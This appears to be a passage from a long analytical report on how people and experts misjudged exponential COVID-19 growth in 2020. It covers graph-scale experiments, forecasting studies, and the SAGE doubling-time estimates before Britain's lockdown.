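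*Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments* (Ryan and Evers, 2021) found more consistent effects on attitudes in several experiments on MTurk. In the largest, 891 participants saw graphs of case numbers in the United States and three other countries. Those who saw logarithmic graphs expected less growth, thought the virus less dangerous and saw less need for government and personal action than those who saw linear graphs. In a smaller experiment with 265 participants, average ratings on seven-point scales were 4.48 with the logarithmic graph and 5.30 with the linear one for speed of growth, 5.67 and 5.85 for danger, and 5.16 and 5.42 for strong government measures. In another experiment, a video of under two minutes about logarithmic graphs reduced the differences between the two groups but did not eliminate them.

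The evidence that the logarithmic graphs made forecasts worse is less clear. Ryan and Evers report larger errors with them, but the preregistered tests for their two main forecasting experiments showed no significant difference. They argue that these tests were a poor choice because the tests included extreme answers and had too little statistical power. Even in their preferred analysis, neither scale consistently produced lower forecasts. Most individual forecasts were too low on both scales (77% with real data and 72% with an invented exponential outbreak).

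Lower ratings of growth are also not necessarily mistakes. The main experiment asked how participants expected the growth rate to change. When that rate falls, the line on a logarithmic graph flattens, while the line on a linear graph can keep getting steeper. In the week after 18 April, American deaths grew by 39%, a doubling time of about 15 days, so someone who saw the growth slowing was right. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ryan and Evers found much the same effect for countries where growth had not yet slowed.

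Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, found no effect on attitudes. From 3 to 5 April, 2,500 Canadians saw a linear graph of the country's cases, a logarithmic one or no graph. The three groups supported the instruction to stay at home almost equally and expected people to return to work at about the same time. Support had little room to rise, since 54% of respondents chose 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. Sevi and colleagues suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds or had already seen plenty of both kinds of graph.

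### Reading a graph and forecasting from it

The best evidence for logarithmic graphs comes from *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021). In April 2020, 122 volunteers received an explanation of logarithmic scales, then saw graphs of the first 20 days of invented outbreaks and estimated the number of cases on day 30, which ranged from 2,000 to 10,000. The outbreaks grew by an average of 31% to 38% a day, and the growth rate gradually fell. The case axis ended at 1,000 on half the graphs, which suited the data, and at 10,000 on the other half, as if the graph also had to fit a country with a much larger epidemic.

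At 31% growth, forecasts from logarithmic graphs were close to the correct number, and at 34% they were still better than those from linear graphs. At 36% to 38%, people underestimated on every type of graph, most severely on the linear graph with the tall axis. The other three versions hardly differed, so a linear graph with a suitable axis did about as well as a logarithmic one. The tall axis matters because newspapers often plotted several countries on one graph. In early March, Britain's curve looked nearly flat on a linear graph scaled to Italy's epidemic, even though the two epidemics were growing in a similar way.

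Hutzler and colleagues conclude that logarithmic graphs help people detect exponential growth both early in an epidemic and when that growth returns. That is plausible, but their volunteers only forecast numbers. They didn't have to distinguish a growing outbreak from a stable one or notice a second wave.

Romano and colleagues mainly tested whether people could read past changes from a graph, while Hutzler and colleagues tested forecasts during rapid growth. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) asked the same 95 Lithuanian students of languages or computer science both kinds of question. The students saw invented case numbers for Spain, the Czech Republic and Finland, in which the Czech outbreak trailed Spain's by a few days and Finland's stayed small.

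| Task | Correct on linear graph | Correct on logarithmic graph |
|---|---|---|
| Read Spain's cases on day 6 | 86% | 42% |
| Say when Spain's daily cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say whether Czech cases would grow like Spain's or Finland's | 60% | 96% |

Linear graphs were better for reading what had happened, and logarithmic graphs for recognising which course an outbreak was on. Students forecasting a number for the Czech Republic guessed too low on the linear graph and too high on the logarithmic one. Many read the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic graph as 500 instead of about 300, and the same kind of misreading may have inflated the American forecasts. The computer scientists did no better than the language students at first, but they improved more after both groups received a short lesson.

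The difference between tasks explains most of the disagreement between studies about comprehension, but not a result from Ryan and Evers. They asked 384 people to rank three countries by how soon cases would double. This task should favour logarithmic graphs, but the scale made no difference to accuracy. Unlike Hutzler's participants, theirs had no introduction to logarithmic scales, and in another of their experiments only 43% could identify the main feature of a logarithmic graph.

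The conflict over attitudes probably arises more from differences in the questions asked. Ryan and Evers mostly asked people to judge the situation a graph showed, often in foreign countries, while Sevi and colleagues asked Canadians about a rule they were already living under. People are likely to have firmer opinions about a rule they live under. Even in Ryan and Evers's work, the scale affected whether Americans planned to increase their mask use and distancing, but not their overall intentions to do either.

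### What a ministry or a newspaper could change

A health ministry could give doubling times instead of percentages, and dates as well as case numbers. In the Swiss example, a press release on 25 March could have projected a million infections by 24 April without measures and by 13 June with them. It could also have given the projected totals for 24 April, about a million without measures and about 13,000 with them, and the difference between the two. Readers would then not have to calculate exponential growth themselves, which is safer than relying on better wording to help them do it.

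Giving dates also carries a risk, because the country in this example still reaches a million infections, only later. *On COVID-19 Modelling*, a mathematical paper, notes that lengthening the doubling time postpones the peak of an epidemic without preventing it. The growth rate is the difference between the rate at which people infect others and the rate at which they stop being infectious. Doubling the doubling time halves this difference, so the epidemic still grows, however many times a government does it. A ministry that announces 50 days gained should therefore also explain how it will use them, or what it would take to bring the reproduction number below 1.

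A linear graph suits a story about how many people died this week, while a logarithmic one suits a comparison of countries at different stages, provided the newspaper explains the scale and prints the latest number beside each curve. Engler, Hutzler and Hawelka (2025), in *An extended logarithmic visualization improves forecasting accuracy for exponentially growing numbers*, found that adding small marks between the labelled ones on the axis did not make estimates more accurate. Forecasts did improve when they moved the vertical axis to the right and extended the horizontal axis to the forecast date. Romano and colleagues recommend using a linear graph by default, or at least showing both graphs together, but they did not test showing both.

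In *The Effect of Smoothing on the Interpretation of Time Series Data* (2023), people who continued COVID-19 graphs by hand drew lower future case numbers when the graph included a seven-day average. The effect was slight on a 30-day graph and strong on a 360-day one. An average of the past seven days also lags behind a growing epidemic. If daily cases double every three days, the average is 56% of the latest daily figure, which is equivalent to adding two and a half days to the reporting lag.

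Any of these changes would be easy to make, but there is little evidence that they would alter decisions. Schonger and Sele measured students' estimates, but did not ask whether those who understood the benefit of distancing supported it more. The graph experiments recorded opinions and intentions, and none of them tracked what people did afterwards or tested ministers and their advisers. Scientific training may not protect advisers from misreading a logarithmic axis, since Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite earlier work in which even professional ecologists read linear graphs more accurately than logarithmic ones. The Canadian experiment came closest to ordinary news reading because it showed people a single graph much like those in newspapers, and people who saw no graph gave the same answers as those who saw one.

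## What experts and laypeople forecast in spring 2020

Infectious disease modellers work with exponential growth, so they should be the least likely to assume that an outbreak will grow linearly. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports their forecasts for the United States from 13 weekly surveys between mid-February and mid-May 2020. Forty-one modellers took part, about 19 in each survey. For most early questions, they gave the smallest and largest numbers they thought possible and the number they thought most likely. McAndrew and Reich turned each answer into a probability distribution and averaged the distributions into one forecast.

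### The modellers' case forecasts

In the first four surveys, the pooled forecast for confirmed cases at the end of the same week was 51% too low on average. In the first survey, just over 60% of the experts thought the country would pass 100 cases by 1 April, Reich recalled in an interview reposted by This Song Is Sick, *Here's How More Than 20 Infectious-Disease Experts See Coronavirus Playing Out*. The country had 7,038 cases by 18 March.

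The worst miss came in the fifth survey, on 16 and 17 March, which asked how many cases the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would report on 29 March. The consensus was about 20,000, with an 80% interval from 10,500 to 81,500, according to a FiveThirtyEight article quoted by the blog Power Line. The actual count was 139,061. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports, based on a chart in the same article, that the count exceeded the highest number 15 of the 18 experts had thought possible.

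The US count rose from 1,312 cases on 12 March to 4,661 on 17 March. Adding the same number of cases every day would have led to about 12,700 by 29 March, and continuing the same growth rate to about 98,000. The consensus was much closer to the first figure, which gives a rough idea of what went wrong. Growth sped up after the survey, but that accounts for only a factor of 1.4 in the sevenfold error.

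However, the experts may have had a good reason to forecast slower growth in confirmed cases. Hot Air (2020), a political blog, pointed out that the country was carrying out only 10,000 to 15,000 tests a day at the time of the survey, but about 100,000 a day by 29 March. If testing had stayed at the lower level and one test in ten had been positive, twelve days would have added 12,000 to 18,000 cases, for a total of 17,000 to 23,000. An expert who expected testing to stay limited could therefore have forecast 20,000 cases while understanding how fast infections were growing. McAndrew and Reich don't report how the experts reached their numbers, so both explanations remain possible.

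The same experts' forecast of deaths makes it less likely that they too were thinking linearly. Fewer than 100 Americans had died by mid-March, yet the consensus was 195,000 deaths by the end of the year, and the pooled forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000. The actual number was 336,802, so the experts were wrong by a factor of 1.7 over nine months, compared with a factor of seven over 12 days. Extending a line from 100 deaths would not give 195,000, so they probably started from how many people the virus would eventually infect and kill, which doesn't require a daily growth rate. A model that the federal government used in late March projected 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

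Politicians' forecasts are weaker evidence of what they believed. *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* attributes President Trump's low forecasts mostly to a deliberate attempt to spread optimism and limit containment measures.

The modellers also knew that official figures missed many infections. Their median estimates of the share detected ranged from 6% to 16%, or roughly 6 to 16 infections for every confirmed case. A 12-day reporting lag would produce about the same ratio at a doubling time of three to five days. The modellers allowed for far more missed infections than the MTurk users in Banerjee's experiment, who added only 10%. Their allowance was still too small for early March, because the country was hardly testing. Most models fitted a year later gave total infections for that time 100 to 1,000 times higher than experts and models had estimated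 then, though these later estimates are very uncertain.

A week after the large error, the modellers' consensus forecast for 29 March had risen to 117,000 cases, only 16% too low. Given the 33,404 cases counted on 22 March, this forecast implies a doubling time of 3.9 days, compared with the actual 3.4. A straight line from the previous five days would have given about 74,000, so the modellers were clearly projecting exponential growth by then, and most of their remaining error came from underestimating the growth rate. SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group, was also trying to estimate a doubling time from patchy data that month.

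From the fifth survey on, the pooled week-ahead forecasts were off by an average of only 2.5%. McAndrew and Reich note that accuracy improved after they began sending the experts weekly feedback on 9 March. The feedback may have helped, but the largest error came a week after it started, and the task became easier as growth slowed in April. The average also understates the size of the errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the mid-March survey, the 80% interval for 22 March had an upper limit of 24,180, so the central forecast was more than a quarter too low. For the average to be as small as 2.5%, some of the later forecasts must have been too high.

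### Ordinary Americans in March and April

In *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022) gave MTurk users a similar task. On about 27 March, participants saw the national case count at five weekly points (68, 319, 2,183, 19,367 and 96,968) and forecast the totals three, six and nine days later. Another group, which included many of the same people, did the same on 7 April with updated counts. The table compares their nine-day forecasts and the modellers' mid-March forecast with two mechanical forecasts, one that continues the last daily increase and one that continues the last growth rate.

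| Forecast | Last count | Straight line | People's forecast | Constant growth rate | Actual count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modellers, 17 to 29 March | 4,661 | 12,700 | 20,000 | 98,000 | 139,000 |
| MTurk users, 27 March to 5 April | 96,968 | 197,000 | 270,000 | 769,000 | 341,000 |
| MTurk users, 7 to 16 April | 393,782 | 662,000 | 752,000 | 976,000 | 678,000 |

People's forecasts always fell between the straight-line and constant-growth forecasts, and closer to the straight line. Because the epidemic was slowing down, this same tendency led to a large underestimate in mid-March, a smaller one in late March and an overestimate in April, when the straight line was off by 2%. The MTurk users still forecast less than constant growth implied, even though comparing their forecasts only with the outcome would suggest that they had overcome exponential growth bias within 11 days.

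To test whether participants had learned from the news between March and April, Fansher and colleagues showed both sets of numbers to new participants at the same time, as data from a hypothetical country. These participants also underestimated with the March numbers and overestimated with the April ones, so the shape of the curve explains the change better than learning does.

The averages probably make ordinary Americans look better at forecasting than they were, because Fansher and colleagues excluded 400 of the 1,198 people in the March experiment for forecasting a total below the number of cases already recorded, which is impossible for a cumulative count. Among those who remained, people who saw a table forecast somewhat more accurately than people who saw a graph, so a newspaper could also print the numbers instead of choosing between linear and logarithmic axes. Participants who forecast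 more cases tended to expect social distancing to last longer, but the correlations were weak (0.15 in March and 0.10 in April).

### British forecasts for the end of the year

In April 2020, mostly between the 7th and the 12th, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople to make the same four estimates for the end of the year. The experts were mainly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians recruited through social media, and only 19 were epidemiologists. For each estimate, participants also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

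| Estimate for 31 December 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Experts whose range contained the outcome | Laypeople whose range contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

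Only the first outcome is a count. Recchia and colleagues derived the others from a later estimate of the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die.

Experts forecast more accurately than laypeople, but both groups expected far fewer deaths than occurred. Laypeople underestimated infections by a factor of 25 but overestimated the British fatality rate by a factor of more than three. These errors partly cancelled out, and their estimate of deaths was too low by a factor of about four. Someone who mistook confirmed cases for all infections would make both errors, because early tests went disproportionately to seriously ill people. Numeracy only partly made up for a lack of expertise. The quarter of laypeople with the highest numeracy scores estimated 800,000 infections, and only 12% of them gave a range that contained the outcome.

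These answers are weak evidence of whether people can project exponential growth, because Britain was already in lockdown and the death toll by December depended largely on how long restrictions lasted and whether a second wave followed. An earlier German survey, which Recchia and colleagues cite, is a closer test. In mid-March, its participants estimated how many Germans would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year, and the actual toll passed their median estimate after 16 days.

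The British survey is better evidence of overconfidence. If participants' 75% ranges had been accurate, an average of three out of each person's four would have contained the outcome. Experts averaged 1.8 and laypeople 0.5. Participants gave their best estimate before their range, which tends to keep ranges narrow, but this applied to both groups. A forecaster who gets the direction and growth rate wrong can still warn a minister properly if the range is wide enough to include the bad outcome, but most of these ranges were too narrow.

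Averaging several experts' forecasts helps, because the pooled range also reflects their disagreements. All 13 of McAndrew and Reich's pooled 90% intervals for the coming week contained the actual count, and they suspect the intervals were, if anything, too wide. But pooling can't correct an error that most of the experts share. In an earlier version of the paper, McAndrew and Reich (2020), *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 outbreak*, the pooled mid-March case forecast scored worse than a benchmark that spread its probability evenly over the range of the experts' answers.

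### Forecasts that were too high

Other forecasts in 2020 failed because they did not allow for growth slowing. In spring, a team adapted a model from Imperial College London to Sweden, which had avoided a strict lockdown. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that the team projected a median of 96,000 deaths under the current strategy, with an interval from 52,000 to 183,000, and demand for intensive care more than 40 times the pre-pandemic capacity. According to *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work*, the projection covered deaths by 1 July, when Sweden had recorded 5,689. The median projection was about 17 times that number, and at least a fifth of intensive-care capacity was unused at the peak. By February 2022, after several more waves, 15,883 people had died.

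That projection was a forecast for the policy Sweden was actually following, so it was wrong. Imperial's figure of 2.2 million American deaths, by contrast, described what would happen if nobody responded to the epidemic. Reich said at the time that this scenario would not happen, given how much was already under way, and the surveyed modellers put the chance of more than 1.5 million deaths at about 6%.

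Epidemic models that ignore changes in behaviour can underestimate how contagious a virus is at the start and overestimate the final toll. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) compares four models fitted to deaths from the first American wave in 19 states and the District of Columbia. In the standard model people's contacts never change, while in the three alternatives people infect fewer others as deaths rise. The alternatives fitted better in at least 18 of the 20 places. The standard model gave a lower basic reproduction number (the value of R before anyone is immune or changes their behaviour) but a larger total number of infections. With constant contacts, an epidemic can slow down only by running out of people to infect, so the standard model can reproduce a peak that people in fact brought about by staying at home only with a great many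 infections.

A model can also fit past cases closely and still overestimate later ones. In *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County*, a model of the 2014 outbreak in Liberia matched the cases of June and July to within about ten on average. But when it was extrapolated to 1 November on the assumption that behaviour would not change, half of the simulations gave at least 13,411 cases, far more than occurred. A model that included growing awareness of the disease fitted the whole outbreak well.

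Some overestimates do little harm. *Navigating hospitals safely through the COVID-19 epidemic tide* reports that one university hospital used data from earlier epidemics elsewhere to plan for 116 patients on general wards and 47 in intensive care. The hospital had 66 and 34, respectively. Planning for only 20 intensive-care patients would have been a much worse mistake.

### When to extrapolate the exponential

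Following the advice to "extrapolate the exponential" in mid-March would have produced a forecast of 98,000, much closer to the true number than the modellers' consensus of 20,000. Ten days later, the same advice would have produced a forecast more than twice the true number, which was worse than the average MTurk user's.

The counts available at the time showed some signs of the difference. From 7 to 12 March American cases multiplied by 3.9, and in the next five days by 3.6, so the growth rate was nearly steady. The participants who forecast on 27 March could see that the weekly factor had fallen from 8.9 to 5.0. By 7 April it had gone from 7.4 to 3.2, and then to 1.8 over the last six days. Dividing each count by the previous one is a sensible first step with any series that seems to grow exponentially, including the measures behind forecasts of AI progress. In an epidemic, a forecaster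 also needs to know how many tests laboratories are doing, because a change in testing can move the ratio too, and whether people have begun to stay at home.

Small errors in the growth rate also cause larger forecast errors over longer periods. Starting from 4,661 cases, a doubling time of 2.5 days leads to about 130,000 cases after 12 days, while 3.5 days leads to about 50,000. Calculating both gives a range that reflects the uncertainty better than adding a margin around a single answer.

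Human judgment may be most useful for anticipating turning points in an epidemic. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises two later comparisons of COVID-19 forecasts, one in Germany and Poland and one in the United Kingdom. People tended to forecast cases better than models did, while a combination of models was better at forecasting deaths. That would make sense if people can foresee changes in behaviour and testing, whereas deaths mostly follow from earlier infections.

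A government deciding whether to act needs to know how many cases constant growth would produce, even if it expects growth to slow. In mid-March, 98,000 cases was a reasonable estimate of what would happen if nothing changed. A minister who dismissed it because people would start to keep their distance would have been assuming a response that was still to be decided.

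## Britain from late February to 23 March 2020

Britain is a good case for studying why a decision came late, because a public inquiry has collected the minutes, emails and witness statements from those weeks. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, chaired SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group. Its modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, supplied most of the projections. Vallance and Whitty briefed Prime Minister Boris Johnson and other ministers, who made decisions in Cabinet and COBR, the government's emergency committee. Some of the papers from those weeks contain both a growth rate and a forecast made from it.

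### A plan to flatten the peak

On 21 February, the day news came of locally transmitted cases in Lombardy, the Imperial College London epidemiologist and SAGE member Neil Ferguson emailed Whitty and Vallance. In the *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), he recalls urging them to assume that the virus was already spreading within Britain. Whitty did not think local spread was inevitable and felt it was too early to talk about ending containment, the policy of finding infected travellers and tracing their contacts. Britain was testing almost nobody except recent travellers and their contacts, so it had little chance of detecting local spread. Ten days earlier, SAGE had noted that all eight confirmed cases had caught the virus abroad. Ferguson thought this was uninformative, since the testing rules guaranteed it.

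On 25 February, SAGE discussed a paper by Ferguson's team on closing schools, isolating households and reducing social contact. Strong measures might bring R below 1, but transmission would resume once the government lifted them. Whitty immediately responded that this could push the epidemic into the autumn or winter, when hospitals are under most pressure. For the next two weeks, SAGE asked its modellers for ways to flatten the peak without causing a second one.

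Epidemiologists call this strategy mitigation. It lets the epidemic run its course but spreads infections over a longer period, so that fewer people need a hospital bed at the same time. The alternative, suppression, brings R below 1 so that the epidemic shrinks. A government that wants suppression should always act as early as possible. Ferguson explains that a government pursuing mitigation can wait, preferably until about a month before the peak, because measures that are too effective only postpone infections until after the measures end. Until 13 March, SAGE discussed the timing of measures only in terms of mitigation.

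The government published its action plan on 3 March, with phases named contain, delay, research and mitigate. According to a summary paper for SAGE that day, patients in the reasonable worst case would need far more beds than the health service had, even with the measures then under discussion. Two days later, SAGE acknowledged for the first time that the virus was spreading in the community but still saw no scientific grounds for abandoning containment, though Ferguson disagreed.

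On 10 March, Ferguson asked the Downing Street officials at the SAGE meeting if they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. In an email to one of them later that day, he wrote that the current plan had a rational basis as long as the prime minister and Cabinet understood and accepted this outcome. He thought the worst course would be to choose mitigation, decide later that its consequences were unacceptable, and change policy in the middle of a national crisis. From 13 March, the government asked people with symptoms to isolate at home.

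### Ten days in March

SAGE met again on 13 March. According to *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), its members now believed that the country had more cases than they had expected, because the data reached the modellers five to seven days late. Britain might therefore be "further ahead on the epidemic curve", but it remained on "broadly the same epidemic trajectory". SAGE had raised its estimate of the number of cases, but not of how fast they were growing. With a lag of five to seven days, the true number of cases would be 2 to 2.6 times the number in the data if cases doubled every five days, but 3.2 to 5 times if they doubled every three.

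At the same meeting, Ferguson asked NHS England's representatives whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation scenarios. They said no. It was the first time he had heard them say so on the record. The next day, his team prepared slides comparing mitigation with suppression, and he believes senior ministers saw them on 15 March.

On 16 March, the Imperial team published its modelling as Report 9, which concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy. Johnson asked the public that day to avoid non-essential contact and told whole households to isolate if one member had symptoms. He warned that without drastic action, cases could double every five or six days, which was SAGE's estimate from the same day. Vallance told the press conference that the epidemic would double about every five days.

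The table shows how the estimates changed. Whitty listed most of SAGE's figures in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), and the figures given to ministers come from minutes and briefings the inquiry collected. The intensive-care estimates come from SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) and from *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020).

| Date | Who gave or received the estimate | Doubling time |
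|---|---|---|
| 28 January | SAGE | 3 to 4 days |
| 3 February | SAGE | 4 to 5 days |
| 4 March | SAGE, assumption for the UK | 4.6 days |
| 16 March | SAGE, UK cases | 5 to 6 days |
| 18 March | SAGE | 5 to 7 days |
| 18 March | Whitty to the prime minister | 5 to 6 days |
| 20 March | SPI-M-O, intensive-care cases | 3 to 5 days |
| 20 March | Whitty to COBR | 4 to 5 days |
| 21 March | Vallance to ministers | Slightly under 5 days |
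| 23 March | SAGE, intensive-care patients | 3 to 4 days |
| 23 March | Vallance to COBR | 3 to 5 days |

SAGE's estimate of the doubling time grew longer from January until 18 March. Its first estimate, made when nearly all the data came from China, was closer to the rate later seen in British hospitals than any estimate ministers heard in the week of 16 March.

Whitty's paper of 18 March, written for Johnson and the health secretary, calculated exponential growth correctly but used the wrong rate. London had 800 intensive-care beds, and COVID-19 patients occupied just over 100 of them. Whitty projected that the beds would be full in 15 days if the number of patients doubled every five to six days. Going from 100 patients to 800 takes three doublings, or 15 days at five days per doubling. With a doubling time of three days, the beds would have been full in nine days.

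The government announced on 18 March that schools would close. SAGE expected to wait two to three weeks for reliable data on the effect of the measures already in place, by which time London's beds might be full. Whitty's paper acknowledged this and suggested checking sooner whether people were complying. On 20 March, SPI-M-O reported that London would very likely exceed its intensive-care capacity by the end of the month, even if the government introduced further measures that day. It had assumed a reproduction number of 2.4 but could not rule out one above 3. That evening, Johnson told pubs and restaurants to close.

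At a meeting of ministers on 21 March, Vallance gave the modelling group's estimate of the doubling time, which was slightly under five days. Someone objected that the figures in the briefing pack were wrong, and that deaths and intensive-care cases were not doubling at that rate. Whitty had just reported that London had 193 COVID-19 patients in intensive care, up from 143 the day before. At that pace, the number would double every 2.3 days, although a single day's increase is weak evidence.

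By 23 March, SAGE estimated that the number of intensive-care patients was doubling every three to four days, and doubted that people had reduced their contacts enough. Ministers were warned that day not to be "falsely reassured" because hospitals were still coping, since the number of people needing critical care would grow exponentially. Johnson announced the lockdown that evening.

### How fast cases were really doubling

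*Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimated how fast cases grew across Europe before governments imposed strong restrictions. For each country, the researchers fitted an exponential curve to about nine days of confirmed cases, starting when the total reached 20. The doubling time was three days on average and ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 days. In the nine days after 13 March, British cases kept doubling in just under three days and rose eightfold.

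Pellis and colleagues used data up to the end of March, which SAGE did not yet have on 13 March. But they found a doubling time of just over three days in Italy's figures for late February. The early published research, mainly on China, had mostly put the doubling time at five to seven days.

Ferguson thinks three days is too short for Britain. The official total rose from 319 cases on 9 March to 1,543 on 16 March, which implies a doubling time of 3.1 days, but testing also increased, from an average of 1,956 tests a day in the week to 8 March to 5,255 a day in the following week. Ferguson prefers hospital figures. The number of newly diagnosed patients in English hospitals doubled every 3.7 days from 16 to 22 March, and comparing that week's total of 2,836 with the next week's 9,117 gives a doubling time of 4.2 days. People entered hospital about nine days after infection on average, so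 the 3.7-day figure reflects infections from 7 to 13 March. The 4.2-day figure may partly reflect the advice of 16 March, which would make the doubling time look longer.

Pellis and colleagues answer this kind of objection with Italian hospital and intensive-care admissions, which depend less on testing and doubled every two to three days. British hospital figures suggest a doubling time closer to four days than three. Even four days is shorter than the five to seven days that SAGE still considered reasonable on 18 March.

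The climate scientist James Annan explains in *Vallance vs Vallance vs SAGE* (2023) why a difference of two days matters so much. He calculates how many current infections 100 reported cases imply, using a 12-day reporting lag he takes from the SAGE modeller John Edmunds. The three- and five-day rows below are his example, and the four- and six-day rows use the same method.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 12 days | Infections now | Days until there are 1,600 |
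|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 4 days | 3 | 800 | 4 |
| 5 days | 2.4 | about 530 | 8 |
| 6 days | 2 | 400 | 12 |

A planner who revises the estimated doubling time from five days to three therefore loses eight days of preparation at once. If Ferguson is right that the doubling time is four days, the planner loses four days. The calculation leaves out infections that nobody ever detects, but these would raise every row by the same proportion.

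A shorter doubling time also makes the epidemic harder to stop. If the time between one infection and the next stays the same, faster growth means that each infected person infects more people. Annan pairs the five-day estimate with an R of 2.4 and the three-day estimate with an R of about 3.2. To stop growth, people must reduce their contacts to less than 1/R of the normal level:

- With an R of 2.4, contacts must fall below 42% of normal. At 40%, R becomes 2.4 × 0.4 = 0.96, and the epidemic shrinks.
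- With an R of 3.2, contacts must fall below 31%. At 40%, R is 3.2 × 0.4 = 1.28, and the epidemic keeps growing. At 30% it is 0.96.

A policy that cuts contacts by 60% would succeed in the first case and fail in the second.

The exact pairings of doubling time and R are open to question. Annan attributes a five-day doubling time to Report 9, but Ferguson gives 4.2 days for the report's scenario with an R of 2.4. Ferguson says five days was the doubling time for imported infections and for an R of 2, the lowest his team tried. Pellis and colleagues show that growth of about 28% a day is compatible with an R anywhere from 2 to 5, depending on when infected people pass on the virus. The direction of the effect isn't in doubt, though. Ferguson's team later raised its estimate of R to between 2.8 and 3, and concluded that only the strictest policy in Report 9 could have been expected to suppress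 the epidemic.

### When SAGE recognised the faster growth

Vallance has repeatedly said that SAGE recognised the faster growth in mid-March and so changed its advice. He told a House of Commons committee in July 2020 that the modelling group had seen the doubling time fall to three days, "instead of six or seven days", and that SAGE then advised introducing the remaining measures as soon as possible. In evidence to the Inquiry, he dated the new understanding to the weekend of 14 and 15 March. If that is right, ministers had the correct growth rate and urgent advice a week before they imposed the lockdown.

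Annan disagrees, and the minutes support him on the doubling time. SAGE's estimate was still five to six days on 16 March and five to seven on 18 March. SPI-M-O's statement of 20 March was the first official paper that month to mention three days, and SAGE revised its estimate to three to four days on 23 March. Annan suspects that Vallance confused the weekend of 14 and 15 March with the following one.

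Some modellers had shorter estimates earlier. Ferguson had calculated a doubling time of 3.8 days from British cases reported up to 12 March. He used it for the fastest-growing scenario in Report 9, which his team presented to SAGE on 16 March. One or two SPI-M-O groups had also plotted the rising case total and read a three-day doubling time from it. Vallance may be remembering these discussions. But Johnson and the public heard a figure of five or six days, and Whitty used the same figure for London's hospitals two days later.

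Annan's other claim, that SAGE was not calling for urgent and strict action from 16 March, goes too far. Ferguson describes that day's meeting as a major turn towards introducing stronger measures quickly, and the minutes show that SAGE recommended additional social distancing as soon as possible. On 18 March, SAGE advised closing schools nationally "as soon as practicable". But SAGE did not call for a mandatory lockdown at either meeting, and it still expected the announced measures to have a significant effect if people followed them. On 19 March, Whitty told Downing Street officials that these measures and the school closures should bring R below 1 if at least 75% of people complied.

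Ferguson attributes SAGE's greater urgency in mid-March to the government's decision that overwhelmed hospitals were unacceptable, and to early intensive-care data, which suggested that the epidemic was further advanced than SAGE had thought. The urgency apparently did not come from a revised estimate of the growth rate.

According to the *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published in November 2025, it was clear by 13 March that cases were several times higher than previously estimated and that slowing the spread might not be enough to protect hospitals. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, which modelling suggests would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England. Its chair, Baroness Hallett, writes in the *Module 2 Report* that by mid-March the UK's governments had received "clear and compelling advice" about the loss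 of life that exponential growth would cause.

This is closer to Vallance's account than to Annan's, but it doesn't settle their dispute about the doubling time. Both documents rely on the number of cases and the danger to hospitals, and neither gives a date for the three-day estimate. Hallett's description of the advice is stronger than SAGE's wording on 18 March, when its members thought measures short of a lockdown might be enough.

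### Why the government waited

The delay has different explanations in different weeks. Until 13 March, the decision to flatten the peak explains most of it. Advisers who expected mitigation to work best close to the peak had a reason to wait even if they knew exactly how fast cases were growing.

There is some doubt, though, about how many people in government understood the projections. Ministers who saw a correct projection but didn't believe it would not have knowingly accepted its consequences. Ferguson felt that officials treated the projections as unlikely to come true, so he asked them about thousands of deaths a day. He also saw no sign of the emergency hospital building and brutal triage plans he would have expected if the government had accepted such an epidemic. Hallett similarly calls February 2020 "a lost month" and finds that all four UK governments failed to appreciate the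 scale of the threat, partly because of misleading assurances that the country was well prepared.

The strategy also depended on controlling the epidemic more precisely than was possible. The BBC reports that Vallance told the Inquiry scientists had been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer. Pellis and colleagues found that measures typically took at least nine days to affect the figures. In nine days, cases grow 3.5-fold if they double every five days and eightfold if they double every three. A government that had underestimated the growth rate would therefore have been too confident that it could correct a mistake in time.

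After 13 March, the wrong growth rate was the best-documented cause of delay. Whitty compounded growth correctly in his calculation for London's hospitals, but the rate he used gave London at least six more days than a three-day doubling time would have. The wrong rate probably also made milder measures look more promising, since SAGE was still assuming that R was about 2.4. But it can't explain why the government chose mitigation. According to Ferguson, the faster growth made little difference to projected deaths and hospital demand under that strategy. SAGE had also known since 3 March that demand could greatly exceed capacity.

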